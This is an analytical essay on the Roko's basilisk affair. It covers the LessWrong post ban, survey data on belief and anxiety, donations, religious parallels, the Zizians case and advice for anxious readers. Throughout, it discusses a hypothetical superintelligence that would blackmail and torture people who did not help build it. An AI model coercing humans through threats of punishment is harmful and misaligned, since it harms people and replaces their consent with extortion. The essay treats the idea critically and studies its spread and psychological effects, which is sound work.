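Yudkowsky replied angrily, quoting Roko's remark about the nightmares and calling him an idiot. He wrote, partly in capital letters, that superintelligences could have a motive to carry out blackmail only if people thought about them in enough detail. He said he banned the post to spare people horrible nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to hurt anyone foolish enough to think about them that closely.

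In 2014 Yudkowsky explained himself on Reddit and called his outburst foolish. He said he had never believed that an agent pursuing CEV would torture people. He was shocked that Roko had published an idea that Roko himself thought would get its readers tortured. He also feared that some unknown variant of the argument might work. Since readers gained nothing from learning about any of these variants, he saw no reason to leave the post up, however unlikely the harm was.

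The two explanations are compatible. In 2010, Yudkowsky wrote only that the post "potentially" gave superintelligences a motive, and he doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But people who saw only his angry reply could easily conclude that he thought Roko was right, and he later admitted that he should have made his view clear.

### Did the ban protect anyone?

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading information. Instructions for making a weapon carry this risk, as does a description that sets off someone's anxiety disorder. If Roko's argument was sound, his post exposed readers to punishment by telling them about the agent, and it could frighten them even if the argument was unsound.

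Yudkowsky argued that the post had no benefit, so even a tiny chance of harm justified deleting it. But the post had a possible benefit, since Roko was warning the institute about the goal it might give its AI. He could have sent that warning privately, so this is only a weak reason for publishing it. A more serious problem with Yudkowsky's argument is that deleting a post conspicuously can lead more people to hear of the idea.

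Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reader in 100 becomes badly distressed. If Yudkowsky had left the post up and 2,000 people had read it, 20 would have been distressed. If 200 people read it before he deleted it, and publicity about the deletion brought the idea to 100,000 others, about 1,000 would have been distressed.

The argument attracted considerable publicity. In July 2014, *Slate* called the idea "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned it later that year. The singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 music video. A theatre festival in Washington staged a play called *Roko's Basilisk* in 2018, and a 2025 episode of the television series *Black Mirror* refers to the idea.

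LessWrong ended the ban in 2015, although moderators could still remove low-quality discussions, and published its own account of the affair that October. The next year, a survey of people who used LessWrong or related blogs asked about the basilisk. According to *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, the survey ran from 24 March to 1 May and had 3,083 respondents. When asked whether they knew what the thought experiment was, 73% of the 2,077 who answered said yes. Of those who said where they had read the argument, only a fifth named Roko's post, and almost as many named RationalWiki.

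If the ban was meant to stop people from encountering the idea, it failed. The survey doesn't show how many would have heard of it without the ban, since a story about a machine that tortures people might have spread anyway. The ban also made it harder for worried readers to get help. The person who started RationalWiki's article said they had been getting emails from LessWrong readers who were obsessing over the basilisk. These readers knew the idea was silly but couldn't talk about it on the site. The person started the article because they couldn't keep answering the emails one by one.

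Yudkowsky's reaction may also have made the idea more frightening. One LessWrong user guessed that fewer than ten people who knew the argument believed it, but that his reaction had led a larger number to avoid it in case it was dangerous.

Another user objected in 2015 that people hear about censorship only when it fails. On Reddit, for example, moderators often remove comments without telling the commenters, and most never notice. This is a fair point about moderation in general, but it does not defend Yudkowsky, who deleted the post in public while shouting at its author. Removing it quietly and explaining the reasons to Roko in private would have given him a better chance of protecting readers. Nick Bostrom suggests in his typology of information hazards that often "the best response is no response", which means carrying on as though no hazard existed.

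### How many people believed it or worried?

Gwern, a writer and longtime LessWrong user, remarked that only a few of the site's users seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. This was one person's impression, but the 2016 survey broadly supports it. He also found it funny that critics confidently described who was affected by the basilisk while talking to people who were not.

| Question | Yes | Qualified yes | No | Number who answered |
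|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 5.1% | 23.1% | 71.8% | 1,469 |
| Have you ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk? | 8.8% | 11.8% | 79.4% | 1,606 |
| Are you worrying about it now? | 1.8% | 3.7% | 94.5% | 1,611 |

In the first row, a qualified yes means that the respondent thought the argument was correct but that, for other reasons, its conclusions did not apply. In the other two rows, it means "yes, but only because I worry about everything".

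Seventy-five people (5.1%) simply called the argument correct, although eight of them also said that they did not know what it was. Fewer than half of the 75 thought that such thought experiments were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, which is odd if they believed that knowing about the agent could get someone tortured. Some may have been joking or careless. The analyst regretted not having asked whether Barack Obama was a hippopotamus, because a few per cent of people will say yes to almost anything. The true figure could also be higher if believers were embarrassed to admit it. However, only eight people refused to say whether they had heard of the basilisk and then answered the next section.

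Respondents also reported the longest time they had ever spent worrying about the basilisk. Of the 1,518 who answered, 714 said they had never worried and 711 chose an hour or less. The remaining 93, or about 6%, had worried for at least a day, and 13 of them for a month or more. According to the published analysis, 93.8% of those who worried did so for no more than an hour, but that figure includes the people who never worried. Without them it is 88%. The shortest answers may mean little, because 804 people reported at least a few seconds of worry, while only 331 said they had ever felt any anxiety.

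*Slate* had quoted a friend of its writer as suggesting that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". In the survey, autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt anxious about it, but the difference was much larger for people with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

All these figures come from volunteers who already knew LessWrong or related blogs. People who had left those blogs because the idea upset them probably did not take part, and people who first hear of it on television may react differently.

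### Did anyone help because of the threat?

In the same survey, respondents who thought the argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and so were those who had ever worried about the basilisk. People capable of worrying about the basilisk probably worry about dangerous AI in general, which is an ordinary reason to support the institute, so the difference may not be evidence that the threat works.

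The amounts also make fear of punishment an unlikely explanation for the donations. Among people who had worried, the most common donation was $10, whereas the agent in Roko's post demanded all of a donor's disposable income. The 5% of respondents who called the argument correct had given $6,601 between them, about 5% of the total. The analyst warned that one person lying about their finances could distort these figures, and thought any money the institute gained from the basilisk was less than it lost through the damage to its cause.

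Nobody compared what people donated before and after they read Roko's argument, so the survey cannot rule out that the argument led a few of them to give more. But the survey provides no good evidence that the threat increased donations.

### A religious argument among atheists

LessWrong users were mostly hostile to religion, so it is surprising that an argument so similar to Pascal's wager caused such a stir there. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler examines this tension as a case of implicit religion, a term for secular commitments that take a religious form. She discusses how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments, and how members of a community that aimed to perfect human rationality came to expect a superintelligence with its own intentions. Her references include 2015 Reddit threads with titles such as "Slaying the Basilisk with Sitizens Mirror", so people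 outside LessWrong were also writing refutations.

The argument could be sound despite its resemblance to religion, but that resemblance may help explain why the idea could frighten people who did not believe it. One LessWrong user, who had always considered hell ludicrously improbable, described being disturbed by its depiction in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. After the user read the novel, hell felt more likely, as if a fictional description were evidence. A vivid account of torture by a machine could have the same effect.

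### Ziz LaSota

In 2025, *The New York Times* reported that the blogger Ziz LaSota had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. She had written on her blog that she came to expect every hostile AI to join in torturing her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world.

This fear is almost the reverse of Roko's, since his benevolent agent would punish people for doing too little. Her case suggests that a person who starts thinking about threats from the future may come to fear a different agent with different demands. It is unclear from the passage how far Roko's argument had persuaded her, or whether the fear changed her behavior.

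Authorities describe LaSota as the apparent leader of a group that outsiders call the Zizians, and have linked its members to six deaths in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont since 2022. As of March 2026, prosecutors had not charged her with causing any of the deaths, according to WTOP News' *Competency review ordered for leader of cultlike Zizians group* (2026). She faced a federal gun charge and several lesser charges, including one of obstructing the investigation into two of the deaths. Her lawyers said she rejects the name Zizian and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

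*A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that in June 2026 prosecutors charged LaSota's associate Michelle Zajko with murdering her own parents. Zajko has denied killing them. At a hearing on 12 November, LaSota asked to represent herself in the federal gun case (Moise, 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*). She has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors had still not charged her with any of the killings.

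None of this establishes that Roko's argument caused a crime. The group's members appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights and gender identity as well as AI, and one person's blog cannot show what motivated others. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, told the *Times* that expecting AI either to bring utopia or to kill everybody already creates some of the dynamics of a doomsday cult. That problem is much more general, since people can have that expectation without having heard of the basilisk.

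### Advice for people who are distressed

In 2023, thirteen years after Roko's post, LessWrong's moderators were hearing from about one new user a month who was worried about the basilisk or some other form of acausal extortion, according to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. That is a small number, but others may have worried without writing to anyone.

When a user was worried, others often explained why such threats do not work on humans, and the user replied with a special case that the explanation had not covered. The post's author found that no explanation fully satisfied people, because they could always wonder whether they had misunderstood something and were still vulnerable. Further analysis tended to keep the anxiety going.

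A reader who had thought about the subject for about ten months wrote in a comment that their main fear was having already thought about it in too much detail, which Yudkowsky's 2010 reply had warned against. The post quotes Critch's essay on acausal normalcy partly to reassure readers, but it made this reader more afraid, because it suggested that agents could deal with each other through arguments alone, without detailed simulations.

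Explanations can still help some people. The person who started RationalWiki's article said the worried emails stopped once the article was online. But the people who sent them already thought the idea was silly and had nowhere to discuss it, while the people the moderators describe had received answers and could not stop looking for more.

The post advises distressed readers to let the worry fade by finding something else interesting to think about, going outside, sleeping and exercising enough, and spending time with friends. If they want to discuss the argument, they could ask a friend to take it seriously for one or two time-limited conversations, preferably in person. It also recommends talking to a therapist, and asking a psychiatrist about depression or anxiety if the thoughts are persistent and intrusive. The author guesses that one of these conditions is relevant in more than 30%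 of cases that last over a month. A commenter adds that a therapist can treat anxiety about acausal trade without understanding acausal trade.

These suggestions come from experience on a forum, and nobody has tested them on people with this particular fear. The author admits not knowing what works and never having seen anyone go from really worried to not worried. Another commenter objected that advice about feelings is not an argument about whether the threat is real. The post does include one such argument: if thinking about acausal threats is dangerous, people should avoid it, and if it is not, worrying about them is a waste of time. More thought might still reveal a useful precaution, but a frightened person who has been repeating the same thoughts for months is unlikely to find one.

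The author accepts that some people can usefully study acausal trade, but compares a distressed reader's urge to keep working on it to the urge to text an ex at two in the morning. Acting on the urge may occasionally be a good idea, but probably only once it is less strong.
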